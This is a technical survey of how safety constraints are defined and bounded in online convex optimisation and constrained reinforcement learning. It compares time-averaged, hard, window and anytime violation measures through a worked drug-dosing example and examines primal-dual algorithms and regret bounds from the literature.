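# Time-averaged versus anytime safety constraints in sequential learning systems

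## What can a safety constraint on a learning system require over time?

A sequential learning system repeatedly makes a choice, observes some of the consequences, and adjusts. Recommender systems, adaptive clinical trials and robots that train in the field work this way. So does reinforcement learning in general, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Some of the system's early choices will be poor because it hasn't learned much yet. Where poor choices can hurt someone, designers add a safety constraint, a limit on harm that the system must stay within while it learns to increase its reward.

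A safety constraint needs a time scale. "At most one serious error per hundred decisions" could apply to the average over a year, to the risk in every single decision, or to a running count that must never exceed a ceiling. Theorists have studied all three versions. A system can satisfy the yearly average while doing all of its harm in the first week.

Most of the vocabulary comes from online learning, the theory of algorithms that make decisions step by step. A round is one step in which the learner acts and receives feedback, and $T$ is the number of rounds. In round $t$ the learner causes harm $h_t$. The constraint sets an allowance $a$ for harm per round, and the round's excess is $e_t = h_t - a$, which is negative when harm is below the allowance. Suppose a program sets the drug dose for 10,000 patients, one per round. Harm is 1 if the patient has a severe reaction and 0 if not. With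 an allowance of 0.01, the excess is 0.99 in the first case and −0.01 in the second.

Safety alone would be easy here, since the program could give everybody a dose too small to matter. Regret is the price of that caution: how much worse the learner did in total than a fixed comparison choice. Yu, Lee and Lee (2026), in *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition*, write it as

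$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big( f_t(x_t) - f_t(x^*) \big),$$

where $f_t$ is the loss in round $t$ (reward with the sign reversed), $x_t$ is the learner's action and $x^*$ is the comparison action, normally the best one that meets the constraint. Theorems in this field bound regret and violation together, and they usually aim for sublinear growth, meaning growth slower than $T$, so that the average per round tends to zero. A bound of order $\sqrt{T}$, written $O(\sqrt{T})$, is typical. Leaving constants aside, it comes to 100 over 10,000 rounds and 1,000 over a million, or 0.01 and 0.001 per round.

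### Three ways to add up violations

Aggarwal (2026), in *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values*, a paper on learners that see harm only through measurement error, sets three measures side by side. The most lenient is terminal violation, the sum of all excesses at the end, with a negative sum counted as zero:

$$\text{terminal} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t\Big).$$

Safe rounds offset harmful ones in this sum. Each unharmed patient gives the dosing program 0.01 of slack, so 99 of them offset one severe reaction. Research on "long-term constraints" began with signed totals of this kind, but objections soon followed. Yuan and Lamperski (2018), in *Online convex optimization for cumulative constraints*, observed that choices with room to spare can cancel the effect of violations. *Regret and Cumulative Constraint Violation Analysis for Online Convex Optimization* (2021)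 likewise objects that the learner can break the limit in many rounds if it compensates with a large margin in others.

Hard violation removes the offsetting. It adds up only the positive excesses:

$$\text{hard} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max(0,\ e_t).$$

Window violation lies between the two. It is the largest total excess over any run of consecutive rounds:

$$\text{window} = \max\Big(0,\ \max_{1 \le s \le t \le T}\ \sum_{i=s}^{t} e_i\Big).$$

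Safe rounds still offset harmful ones within the same window. The learner cannot rely on earlier safe rounds to offset later harm, because a window may start after those rounds and exclude them.

On every run, the three violations satisfy terminal ≤ window ≤ hard. The first inequality holds because the whole run, from round 1 to round $T$, is one of the windows. The second holds because removing the negative excesses from the worst window and adding all the positive ones from outside it gives the hard violation, and neither step can lower the sum. If no round falls below the allowance, all three are equal.

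Aggarwal interprets window violation using a reserve, such as a battery or a credit line, that starts full at capacity $R$. Overspending drains the reserve and underspending refills it, though never above $R$. The reserve covers every withdrawal if and only if $R$ is at least the window violation. Computing the window violation requires tracking only a single balance, which adds each round's excess and resets to zero whenever it turns negative. The highest value the balance reaches is the window violation.

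### One hundred harms in three places

Suppose exactly 100 of the 10,000 patients have a severe reaction. These patients contribute 100 × 0.99 = 99 to the total excess, and the other 9,900 contribute −99. The final sum is therefore zero wherever the reactions fall. Three placements show the differences. In the first, the reactions hit patients 1 to 100; in the second, every hundredth patient; in the third, the last 100.

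| | Rounds 1 to 100 | Every 100th round | Last 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal violation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Peak of the running total | 99 | 0 | 0 |
| Window violation | 99 | 0.99 | 99 |
| Hard violation | 99 | 99 | 99 |

The running total in the second row is the sum of excesses, starting from zero. With early harm, it climbs to 99 over the first 100 patients, then falls by 0.01 per patient until it reaches zero at the end. With evenly spaced harm, it drifts down to −0.99 and returns to zero at every hundredth patient. With late harm, it falls to −99 over 9,900 patients without harm, and the final burst brings it back to zero. A ceiling on the running total therefore rules out the early burst but allows the late one, because the earlier harmless period offsets it. Window violation is the same for both bursts because it measures the climb from the lowest earlier point rather than from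 zero.

Hard violation is 99 in every column because it measures how much harm went over the limit but not when. Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues (2025) recommend it in *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* because, under this measure, a learner cannot make up for large violations in early episodes by playing very safe policies later. This improves on the signed total, but a guarantee that hard violation stays below $\sqrt{T}$, which is 100 for this run, still allows all three columns, including the one in which the first hundred patients all have severe reactions.

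A longer run does not help either. If the program harms its first 100 patients and then keeps exactly to the allowance forever, its terminal and hard violation both stay at 99. The average excess per round is then 0.0099 over 10,000 rounds and 0.000099 over a million. This history is compatible with any sublinear guarantee on either measure.

Yuan and Lamperski square the positive excesses before adding them, which penalises large individual violations more heavily. The 100 severe reactions give a sum of squares of about 98 in each column, whereas 9,900 excesses of 0.01, which add up to the same hard violation of 99, would give 0.99. Like the plain sum, the sum of squares does not depend on when the violations occur.

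The choice among these measures depends on whether later restraint can make up for an earlier violation. In *Online Nonstochastic Control with Adversarial and Static Constraints*, Liu, Yang and Ying (2023) consider the signed total natural for delays in cloud computing but the sum of positive parts better suited to a drone's power limit. Aggarwal's battery example is consistent with this distinction because it concerns stored energy, which a system can replenish. Using less power later does not repair a motor damaged by an overload.

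Readers need to check the formula in each paper, because papers use the same names for different quantities. The worst case is the abbreviation CCV, for "cumulative constraint violation". *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (Sarkar and Sinha, 2025) uses it for the sum of positive parts. *A Simple Reduction Scheme for Constrained Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Contexts* (Sarkar and Sinha, 2026), published four months later, uses it for the signed total. For the dosing program, the first CCV is 99 and the second is 0. The meanings of "soft" and "hard" also vary. Liu and colleagues call the signed total soft and the sum of positive parts hard, whereas *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* (2025) uses "soft constraints" for the sum of positive parts and "hard constraints" for a limit that binds in every round.

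### Limits on every round and on every moment

That last kind of limit is a per-round guarantee. In symbols, for a small failure probability $\delta$,

$$\Pr\big(e_t \le 0 \ \text{ for all } t \le T\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

A single bad round breaks this guarantee, so there are no violations to add up. The three dosing histories would break it at patients 1, 100 and 9,901. *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* gives two conditions for attaining it: a strictly safe strategy exists, meaning one that meets the limit with room to spare, and the learner knows one in advance. The definitions of the measures on the previous pages don't require this advance knowledge.

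An anytime constraint is a limit on accumulated harm at every moment. McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, who gave it its first formal study and found that optimal policies under it are hard to compute in general, define it by

$$\Pr\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{k} h_t \le B \ \text{ for all } k \le T\Big) = 1,$$

with a fixed budget $B$. Their example is a vehicle on a long drive: fuel burned is the cost, the tank is the budget, and the car cannot run on fuel that it will only have later.

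If harm can never be negative, the phrase "for all $k$" adds little, because accumulated harm never falls and so is highest at the end. All three dosing histories break a budget of 50 severe reactions, with the 51st reaction coming at patient 51, patient 5,100 or patient 9,951. Timing matters once some rounds restore budget. McMahan and Zhu model filling stations as negative costs, and the dosing program works similarly if each patient adds an allowance of 0.01. The constraint then applies to the running total of harm minus allowances. The early burst breaks any budget below 99, and the late burst passes even with a budget of zero. This formula lets unused allowance build up without limit, although a real tank has a limited capacity. Aggarwal's reserve includes such a limit, and it would need a capacity of 99 to allow either burst and 0.99 to allow evenly spaced harm.

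### Three meanings of "anytime"

The word "anytime" has two further technical senses, and neither of them forbids harm.

An anytime bound is a bound on regret or violation that holds at every round $t$ without advance knowledge of $T$. Sarkar and Sinha's 2025 algorithm keeps both regret and hard violation to order $\sqrt{t}$, up to logarithmic factors, at every $t$. The earlier method it builds on, by Sinha and Vaze, had a violation bound of order $\sqrt{T}$ at every round, however early. The new bound therefore limits early harm more tightly. In a planned run of 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, it lowers the ceiling on violation at round 100 from 100 to 10, which would exclude the burst at the start.

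The constants spoil this for short runs. Sarkar and Sinha prove the explicit bound

$$4\sqrt{t}\,\sqrt{\log t + 1}\,\big(\log(\log t + 1) + 1\big)\,\log 4t,$$

in units in which no round can add more than one half. At $t = 10{,}000$ the formula gives about 45,000, against a conceivable maximum of 5,000. It drops below that trivial maximum only after roughly four million rounds. The algorithm may do much better in practice, but for a run of 10,000 patients the theorem excludes nothing.

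The remaining sense belongs to statistics. A test or an interval is anytime-valid if it stays correct however often one looks at the data and whenever one stops. Ordinary confidence intervals lack this property: an analyst who checks after every batch and stops at a favourable moment will be wrong more often than the stated error rate. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, survey the methods that repair it. One of them is the confidence sequence, a series of intervals $C_1, C_2, \dots$ for an unknown quantity $\theta$ with

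$$\Pr(\theta \in C_n \ \text{ for all } n \ge 1) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) spells out a simple construction that divides the permitted error $\delta$ among all sample sizes. The $n$-th gets a share of $6\delta/(\pi^2 n^2)$, and the shares add up to $\delta$. The resulting interval is wider than one meant to be checked only once. At $\delta = 0.05$ and 1,000 observations between 0 and 1, it extends 0.095 to either side of the average, compared with 0.043 for the single check.

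*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a sharper anytime-valid interval to estimate how often a language model's answers break a rule. The procedure samples answers until the interval lies entirely above or below the permitted rate. Validity is a property of the evidence, so an interval can show with high confidence that a system does ten times the permitted harm and remain valid while the harm continues.

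The meaning of "anytime" varies even when it describes constraints. Liu and colleagues use "anytime violation" to mean the violation at each time step, so a limit on it applies to each round separately, without adding up violations across rounds.

### In expectation, with high probability, with certainty

A constraint must also specify how it handles chance. A limit in expectation applies to the average over all possible runs. Suppose that 99 out of 100 possible runs of the dosing program harm nobody and one harms all 10,000 patients. The expected number of severe reactions is 100, which meets the allowance exactly. A limit that must hold with high probability, such as 95%, would also permit this program because the disaster has a probability of only 1%, but a limit that must hold with certainty would exclude it. McMahan and Zhu prove that, in their setting, policies that are optimal under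 expected or high-probability limits can exceed an anytime budget by an arbitrary amount.

A safety constraint can be required to hold with high probability over the whole run or in each round, and the per-round requirement is much weaker for the same probability. If the failure probability is 5% for the whole run, 19 runs in 20 contain no violation, whereas 5% in each round would mean about 500 violations in 10,000 rounds.

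The measured violation also depends on whether one averages before or after discarding the negative excesses. Suppose every patient faces an independent 1% risk of a severe reaction. The expected excess is zero in each round, so a hard violation computed from expected harm is zero. Computed from the reactions that actually happen, its expected value is 99. Stradi and colleagues average first, computing positive violation from the policy's mean cost in each episode. Two papers can therefore both report a small sum of positive parts even though one paper's measure allows realised harm to keep occurring.

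The same ambiguity arises in choosing the policy against which regret is measured. Sarkar and Sinha distinguish a policy that meets the limit on average in each round from one whose every possible action meets it. A policy that gives a dangerous dose to one random patient in a hundred can meet the first definition but not the second. A looser condition allows a stronger comparison policy, which makes it harder to keep regret small. When constraints come from a fixed distribution, Yu and colleagues require the comparison action to be safe only on average, and they prove regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ and signed violation of order $\sqrt{T}\log T$, both in expectation and with high probability. When constraints may change arbitrarily, they require the comparison action to be safe in every round, and their bounds of the same order cover hard violation.

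### Seven formulations in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the learner's actions also change the situation it faces next. The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), in which an agent moves through states and collects reward but must keep a second quantity, the cost, under a limit. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and an episode is one complete pass through the task. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) found seven common ways to write the limit. Below, $c_h$ is the cost at step $h$ of an episode, $\xi$ is the threshold, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1 that gives later steps less weight.

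| Formulation | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Expected cumulative cost | $\mathbb{E}\big(\sum_h \gamma^h c_h\big) \le \xi$ |
| State constraint | Expected discounted number of visits to unsafe states $\le \xi$ |
| Joint chance constraint | $\Pr(\text{any visit to an unsafe state}) \le \xi$ |
| Expected cost at each step | $\mathbb{E}(c_h) \le \xi_h$ for every $h$ |
| Cumulative cost, almost surely | $\Pr\big(\sum_h \gamma^h c_h \le \xi\big) = 1$ |
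| Cost at each step, almost surely | $\Pr(c_h \le \xi) = 1$ for every $h$ |
| The same with a changing threshold | $\Pr(c_h \le \xi_h) = 1$ for every $h$ |

The survey shows that the two formulations whose threshold changes at each step are the most general of their kind. The one on expected cost covers the expected cumulative limit and the state constraint. The almost-sure one, which must hold with probability 1, covers the other two almost-sure limits. A limit on a total becomes a step-by-step limit if each step's threshold is set to whatever remains of the total. If the limit is 50 reactions and 49 have already occurred, the next step may add at most 1, and once that is used, later steps may add none. This works because costs in the survey's model cannot be negative.

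Discounting makes a limit sensitive to early harm and nearly insensitive to late harm, which may be the reverse of what a designer expects from a formula that looks like a plain total. If the 10,000 patients are treated as one episode with $\gamma = 0.99$, the early burst has a discounted cost of about 63, evenly spaced harm about 0.6, and the late burst almost zero.

Each of the seven formulas describes a single policy, but a learner tries many policies before it settles on one. Wachi and colleagues therefore also sort algorithms by when safety holds. Algorithms with cumulative limits typically aim for the required level of safety only after learning converges, and only encourage safety before then. Algorithms with almost-sure limits at each step typically try to guarantee safety during training too. An algorithm with a cumulative limit can do serious harm in its first hundred episodes and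 still produce a final policy that satisfies its formula.

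## How do learners satisfy a constraint on average, and when do the violations happen?

A learner held to an average limit may exceed it in some rounds and make up the difference in others. Most algorithms do this by applying a penalty for harm that rises after rounds over the limit and falls after safe ones. The penalty usually starts at zero, and the learner does harm almost unchecked while the penalty climbs. How well such a learner can do overall depends on the benchmark theorists use to measure its regret, and the first important result on that question was negative.

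### A comparison that no learner can match

Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009), in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, proved that when an opponent influences how harmful the actions are, no learner can in general achieve small regret against the best fixed choice whose total excess over the run is at most zero. This comparison seems fair because it lets the fixed choice offset harmful rounds with safe ones, as the learner may. The proof uses a game with two actions, here called bold and cautious, and two kinds of round.

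| | Mild round | Bad round |
|---|---|---|
| Bold action | reward 1, excess −1 | reward 1, excess 1 |
| Cautious action | reward 0, excess −1 | reward −1, excess −1 |

The learner acts without knowing which kind of round it is in. The opponent sends bad rounds for as long as the learner's share of bold actions is above three quarters. If the learner never lets its share fall that far, its average excess stays above one half. Once the share falls to three quarters, the opponent sends an equal number of mild rounds and then restarts the cycle. At the end of each cycle, half of all rounds have been bad, so always being bold would have earned 1 per round with a total excess of zero. The learner has been bold in at most seven eighths of the rounds and has earned at most 7/8 per round. This gap recurs in every cycle, however long the game lasts. When deciding whether to hold back, the learner cannot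 know whether later mild rounds will offset its excess.

Mannor and colleagues also worked out the most that a learner can guarantee, which is 1/2 per round when half of the rounds are bad.

Sarkar and Sinha recount that later authors chose a weaker comparison, a fixed choice that meets the limit in every round. In this game, an equal mixture of the two actions qualifies because its expected excess is −1 in mild rounds and 0 in bad ones. It earns only 1/4 per round when half the rounds are bad. *Cautious regret minimization* (Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues, 2019) proposed an intermediate comparison, a choice that must meet its budget over every window of $K$ rounds. All of these conditions restrict only the comparison choice, so the learner may still break the limit in any round.

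The difficulty disappears if each action's harm is fixed, because a fixed action that meets the limit on average then also meets it every time. Mahdavi, Jin and Yang (2011), in *Trading Regret for Efficiency*, studied this case and gave the "long-term constraint" its name. After each round, the standard algorithm moves its action a little to reduce the loss and then projects it, which means finding the nearest permitted action. Projection can be slow when the set of permitted actions is complicated, so to save computation they skipped it and required only that the total excess over the limit stay small. Their learner is given the constraint in advance, so with more computation it could have met the limit in every round.

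### How the price works

The method that they adapted is called primal-dual, where the action is the primal variable and the price the dual one. In its simplest form the learner repeats three steps:

1. It takes the action with the highest reward minus price times harm.
2. It observes the round's excess $e_t$.
3. It changes the price $\lambda_t$ in proportion to the excess, with a step size $\eta$, but never below zero:

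$$\lambda_{t+1} = \max(0,\ \lambda_t + \eta\, e_t).$$

Suppose a learner chooses between a fast action, with reward 1 and harm 1, and a safe action, with reward 0 and harm 0. The allowance for average harm is 0.1, so the best permitted policy takes the fast action in a tenth of the rounds. The penalty weight on harm, $\lambda$, starts at 0 and is updated with step size 0.01. The fast action is worth $1 - \lambda$, so the learner takes it while $\lambda$ is below 1.

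Each fast round has an excess of 0.9 and raises the Lagrange multiplier by 0.009. After 111 fast rounds the multiplier is 0.999, so the learner takes the fast action once more and the multiplier reaches 1.008. Each safe round has an excess of −0.1 and lowers the multiplier by 0.001. Nine safe rounds bring it back to 0.999, and the learner takes the harmful fast action again. From then on it does harm once every ten rounds, which is exactly the allowed rate.

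In 10,000 rounds, the learner does harm in each of the first 112 rounds and then 988 more times at even intervals, for a total of 1,100 harms and an average of 0.11 per round. The signed excess is 1,100 − 1,000 = 100. Its running total reaches 100.8 in round 112 and then stays between 99.9 and 100.8 until the end. The hard violation is 1,100 × 0.9 = 990, of which the first 112 harms contribute 100.8 and the later harms 889.2. Hard violation keeps growing by 0.9 every ten rounds after the first 112, and algorithms designed to limit it need a different rule.

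### Why the learner never repays the burst

As long as the price does not hit its floor of zero, every round changes it by exactly $\eta e_t$. Adding up these changes over the whole run gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t = \frac{\lambda_{T+1} - \lambda_1}{\eta}.$$

If the constraint's multiplier starts at zero, the signed excess equals the final multiplier divided by the step size. In the example, the final multiplier is 1.000 and the step size is 0.01, so the signed excess is 100. If the multiplier hits its floor, the signed excess is at most this ratio. Supittayapornpong, Huang and Neely (2016), in *Time-Average Optimization with Non-Convex Decision Set and Its Convergence*, prove a similar bound for a broader class of problems.

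The learner keeps to the allowance only because it faces a penalty of about 1 per unit of harm. Since the penalty starts at zero, it equals 1 only while the learner's total harm is 100 units above the allowance. If the learner offset this excess by causing less harm later, the penalty would return to zero and the learner would take the fast action every time.

Engineers who manage communication networks derived the same method in a different way and call it the "drift-plus-penalty" algorithm. They treat accumulated excess as an imaginary queue, $Q_{t+1} = \max(0,\ Q_t + e_t)$, and choose the action with the highest value of $V \times \text{reward} - Q_t \times \text{harm}$, where $V$ sets the weight of reward. *A Probabilistic Sample Path Convergence Time Analysis of Drift-Plus-Penalty Algorithm* (2015) gives the intuition that if the algorithm keeps the queue stable, the average excess cannot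 stay above zero. Setting $V = 1/\eta$ makes the two methods identical, with $Q_t = \lambda_t/\eta$. In the example, $V$ is 100, and the learner takes the fast action while the queue holds fewer than 100 units.

This queue is also the balance used to compute window violation, so the window violation can be calculated from the price. The highest price was 1.008, which corresponds to a window violation of 100.8. An algorithm that keeps its price low relative to its step size therefore limits bursts of violations anywhere in the run.

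Supittayapornpong and colleagues divide a run into a transient phase, in which the Lagrange multiplier moves to its proper level, and a steady state, in which it stays near it. *Time-Average Stochastic Optimization with Non-convex Decision Set and its Convergence* (2014) shows that, under random conditions, the expected distance between the queue and its proper level stays below a constant once the steady state begins, and the average violation counted from that point shrinks in proportion to $1/T$. The example has the same two phases, and its average harm counted from round 113 is 0.0999.

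If the average includes the burst, the debt of 100 keeps the average excess above 0.001 for about 100,000 rounds. Clever compensation cannot always shorten this. In *Energy-Aware Wireless Scheduling with Near Optimal Backlog and Convergence Time Tradeoffs*, Neely (2014) constructs a wireless link for which no algorithm can get within $\epsilon$ of both its power target and its transmission target in fewer than order $1/\epsilon$ rounds, even if it learns all the probabilities after the first round.

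Bursts of harm can recur. Suppose the reward of the fast action doubles to 2 after 5,000 rounds. The penalty on harm then has to rise from about 1 to 2. While it rises, the learner does harm in roughly another 112 consecutive rounds, and the accumulated violation settles near 200.

### How small can the violation be?

The learner has to adjust the penalty on violations over time. In the example, the learner causes harm in every round if the penalty is fixed below 1 and earns no reward if it is fixed above 1. Mahdavi and colleagues similarly prove that, for gradient descent with any fixed penalty, some sequence of losses and some constraint make either the regret or the violation grow in proportion to $T$.

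"Trading Regret for Efficiency: Online Convex Optimization with Long Term Constraints" gives an algorithm that adjusts both the action and the penalty weight on the constraint in small steps of order $1/\sqrt{T}$. Its regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$ and its signed violation is of order $T^{3/4}$. For linear constraints, a second algorithm achieves order $T^{2/3}$ for both. Ignoring constants, the violation bounds over 10,000 rounds are 1,000 and about 464, or 0.1 and 0.046 per round.

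The first algorithm also shrinks the price slightly in every round, to stop it from becoming too large. The update is $\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(e_t - \eta\delta\lambda_t)$, with a constant $\delta$ and the same floor at zero. Adding up the changes as before, and again assuming that the price stays above the floor, gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t = \frac{\lambda_{T+1} - \lambda_1}{\eta} + \eta\delta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lambda_t.$$

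The second term shrinks the multiplier at every step, so the multiplier can stay at 1 only if average harm stays above the limit. The paper suggests $\delta = 4$ for a single constraint with slope at most 1. With that value and $\eta = 0.01$, the example's learner would settle at an average harm of 0.14 instead of 0.10, and its violations would no longer be confined to the start.

Yu and Neely (2016), in *A Low Complexity Algorithm with O(√T) Regret and Finite Constraint Violations*, improved the bound on violation from $T^{3/4}$ to a constant that doesn't depend on $T$, while keeping regret at order $\sqrt{T}$. Their algorithm moves the action in small steps but the price in very large ones. Per unit of excess the price moves by $\sqrt{T}$, which is 100 in a run of 10,000 rounds, compared with 0.01 in the example. They also assume that a strictly safe action exists. When the queue grows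 too long, the appeal of that action outweighs any possible gain in reward, and the queue shrinks. This keeps the price below a multiple of $\sqrt{T}$, and dividing by a step size of $\sqrt{T}$ leaves a constant:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t \le 2G + \frac{\tfrac12(\beta^2+1)R^2 + 2G^2 + 2DR}{\epsilon}.$$

Here $G$ is the largest possible excess in absolute value, $\beta$ and $D$ limit how steeply harm and loss change with the action, $R$ is the greatest distance between two actions, and $\epsilon$ is the margin by which the strictly safe action stays below the limit. If the learner in the example may choose any fraction of the fast action, $G$ is 0.9, $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and the other constants are 1. The bound is then 48, whether the run lasts 10,000 rounds or a million. It holds at every round, so it also limits the opening burst. With an allowance of 0.01, the margin shrinks to 0.01 and the bound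 rises to 498. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the strictest limits, which a designer would set for serious harm.

The algorithm also requires $T$ in advance. When $T is unknown, Yu and Neely restart the algorithm after 2 rounds, then after 4 more, then 8, and so on. Each restart empties the queue and permits a new violation of constant size, even late in the run. A million rounds are divided into about 20 periods this way, and the total violation grows with $\log T$.

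For constraints that vary at random, Yu and colleagues have since removed the need for a strictly safe action. They subtract an adaptive amount from the queue in every round, which keeps it short without a safety margin. The subtractions erase part of the recorded violation, much like the shrinking multiplier in Mahdavi and colleagues' method, and the bound on violation again grows with $T$.

### Repaying the burst or preventing it

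A designer who wants the final sum to be zero can give the algorithm a stricter limit than the real one. Suppose the learner in the example works with an allowance of 0.09 instead of 0.1. Its debt relative to 0.09 still ends at 100, but the difference of 0.01 per round also adds up to 100 over 10,000 rounds, so the signed excess relative to the true allowance is exactly zero. The opening burst barely changes, lasting 110 rounds instead of 112. Afterwards the learner does harm in 9% of rounds instead of 10% until the end of the run, which benefits the people it affects later but not those harmed in the burst.

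Mahdavi and colleagues tighten the limit by a multiple of $T^{-1/4}$, which brings their algorithm's signed violation down to zero but raises regret from order $\sqrt{T}$ to order $T^{3/4}$. At 10,000 rounds, $T^{-1/4}$ is 0.1, which would use up the example's entire allowance even before multiplying by the constant factor, so the theorem becomes useful only in much longer runs.

Starting the Lagrange multiplier higher reduces the burst of violations directly. The signed excess depends on the multiplier's net change, so a learner whose multiplier starts and ends at 1 has a signed excess of zero. The table compares this with other changes to the example. Total reward equals the number of harmful rounds because each use of the fast action produces one unit of reward and one unit of harm.

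| Variant | Harmful rounds in the opening burst | Harmful rounds in 10,000 | Final signed excess | Peak of the running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: price starts at 0, step size 0.01 | 112 | 1,100 | 100 | 100.8 |
| Allowance tightened to 0.09 | 110 | 1,000 | 0 | 99 |
| Step size 0.1 | 12 | 1,010 | 10 | 10.8 |
| Price starts at 1 | none | 1,000 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Price starts at 2 | none | 900 | −100 | 0 |

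With a starting multiplier of 1, the learner begins with a safe round and then does harm once every ten rounds. With a starting multiplier of 2, it takes the safe action 1,001 times before it first does harm, and gives up 100 units of reward that the limit would have allowed. A designer who has to guess the starting multiplier will lose reward if the guess is too high and cause more harm if it is too low.

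The size of these costs follows from the price update. For a learner that knows each round's rewards before it acts, squaring the update and adding up over the run gives

$$\text{Regret}(T) \le \frac{\lambda_1^2 - \lambda_{T+1}^2}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t^2.$$

A higher starting multiplier $\lambda_1$ increases the first term, and a larger step size $\eta$ increases the second, which is why designers do not simply choose a large step. A step of 0.1 causes no problems in the example because nothing changes from round to round, but when rewards and harms fluctuate, a large step makes the multiplier jump with every fluctuation. The usual compromise, $\eta = 1/\sqrt{T}$, makes the initial burst of violations grow with the planned number of rounds, $T$. For a million rounds, the step size is 0.001, and the example's learner does harm 1,112 times in a row.

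Neely uses a higher start for a wireless link, where the queue consists of real data waiting for transmission. He adds "place-holder" data that the link never sends. The controller then makes sensible decisions with a real queue that is always shorter by exactly the amount of fake data. To calculate a safe amount of place-holder data, the controller must know the channel's best transmission rate. In the two-action example, the learner would need to know how much reward it loses by avoiding one unit of harm. A designer often lacks that number for a new system, and the learner finds it through the burst of violations.

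Supittayapornpong and colleagues instead suggest putting decisions into practice only after the transient phase. This works when a computer can calculate the early rounds offline, and it may also work with a simulator that reproduces the real harms accurately. A learner that discovers harm only by acting on real patients or customers cannot skip the phase.

### When an average is the correct requirement

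An average constraint suits resources that later savings can replenish, as long as it doesn't matter whether a unit is used early or late. Yu and Neely name energy and money, which engineers often limit by long-run averages, and advertising, where a client sets a budget for a whole period. Mannor and colleagues have a transmitter's average power in mind. For such resources, later savings can make up for the opening burst, but the learner still needs a large enough reserve to get through it. The burst in the original example requires a reserve of 100.8, so a learner with only 50 runs out during the burst even though its long-run average is nearly correct.

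The violations can also fall on particular users. In Neely's wireless link, the order of service determines which data wait. If the link always sends the newest data first and the designer adds no place-holder, the first data to arrive never leave the queue. In one of Neely's simulations, which did use a place-holder, newest-first service cut the average delay from 236.3 time slots to 20.0, excluding the slowest 2% of packets.

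Mahdavi and colleagues mention a case in which early violations harm nobody. A learner can process a fixed data set one example at a time and output the average of its choices as the final solution. With convex constraints, only that average has to respect the limit, because nobody uses the intermediate choices.

Convenience is a weaker but common reason for using an average. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) finds that many of the complexities of ensuring safety in every round disappear when violations need only be small on average. Mahdavi and colleagues list among the applications of constrained learning a classifier that must keep its average false positive rate below a threshold. This limit has the same mathematical form as an energy budget, but a person wrongly flagged in the first hundred rounds gains nothing when the classifier flags fewer people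 later.

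## What changes when safe rounds cannot offset harmful ones?

The primal-dual learner eventually causes harm at exactly the allowed average rate. Safe rounds don't reduce hard violation, so it grows linearly with the length of the run. To keep hard violation sublinear, a learner has to settle on actions that each meet the limit.

### A limit known in advance

The first results concerned a fixed limit. Yuan and Lamperski's method keeps the sum of squared positive excesses to order $\sqrt{T}$ when regret is also of order $\sqrt{T}$. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, this allows a sum of squares of 100, such as an excess of 0.1 in every round. Those excesses would add up to a hard violation of 1,000, or $T^{3/4}$.

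Yi and colleagues bounded the positive parts directly in *Regret and Cumulative Constraint Violation Analysis for Online Convex Optimization*. Their regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$ and their hard violation is of order $T^{1/4}$, or 10 in the same run. If the losses are strongly convex (they curve upwards at least as sharply as some parabola), both quantities grow only with $\log T$. Yuan and Lamperski's bound on hard violation for such losses was of order $\sqrt{T\log T}$.

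*Constrained Online Convex Optimization with Polyak Feasibility Steps* (2025) shows that a learner can stay within a fixed limit in every round and still achieve regret of order $\sqrt{T}$. After each step that reduces the loss, the algorithm takes a second step that reduces any excess over the limit. Polyak's classical formula sets the length of the second step.

When the learner discovers each round's limit only after acting, no algorithm can guarantee zero violation against every opponent, because an opponent can wait for the first action and then reveal a limit that the action breaks. *Constrained Online Convex Optimization* (Ghosh, 2026) gives this as the reason that researchers control total violation instead. *Safety in the Face of Adversity* (2025) does guarantee zero violation when limits drift gradually, but with regret of order $T^{2/3}$ or $T^{6/7}$, depending on the version of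 the algorithm, even when the total drift stays bounded.

For limits that change arbitrarily, the best bounds before 2024 came from Guo and colleagues, with regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ and hard violation of order $T^{3/4}$. Their algorithm has to solve a full optimisation problem in every round. *CLASP* (2026) applies the squared measure to this setting and keeps the sum of squared violations to order $\sqrt{T}$, which implies the same $T^{3/4}$ bound on hard violation.

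### An exponential weight on past violations

Sinha and Vaze (2024), in *Optimal Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*, lowered the violation to order $\sqrt{T}\log T$ with a much simpler algorithm. The learner chooses a point $x_t$ from a known convex set, such as a box, and then sees the loss function $f_t$ and the excess function $e_t$ for the whole set. Let $D$ be the greatest distance between two points of the set, and let $G$ limit how steeply either function can change. Each round has four steps:

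1. The learner replaces every negative excess by zero, which gives $e_t^+(x) = \max(0, e_t(x))$.
2. It divides the loss and the clipped excess by $2GD$. In these scaled units no round can add more than one half to the violation.
3. It adds the round's clipped excess to a running total $Q_t$ and forms the combined loss
$$f_t(x) + \lambda e^{\lambda Q_t}\, e_t^+(x), \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{T}}.$$
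4. It moves a short step in the direction in which the combined loss falls fastest, and returns to the nearest point of the set if the step has led outside.

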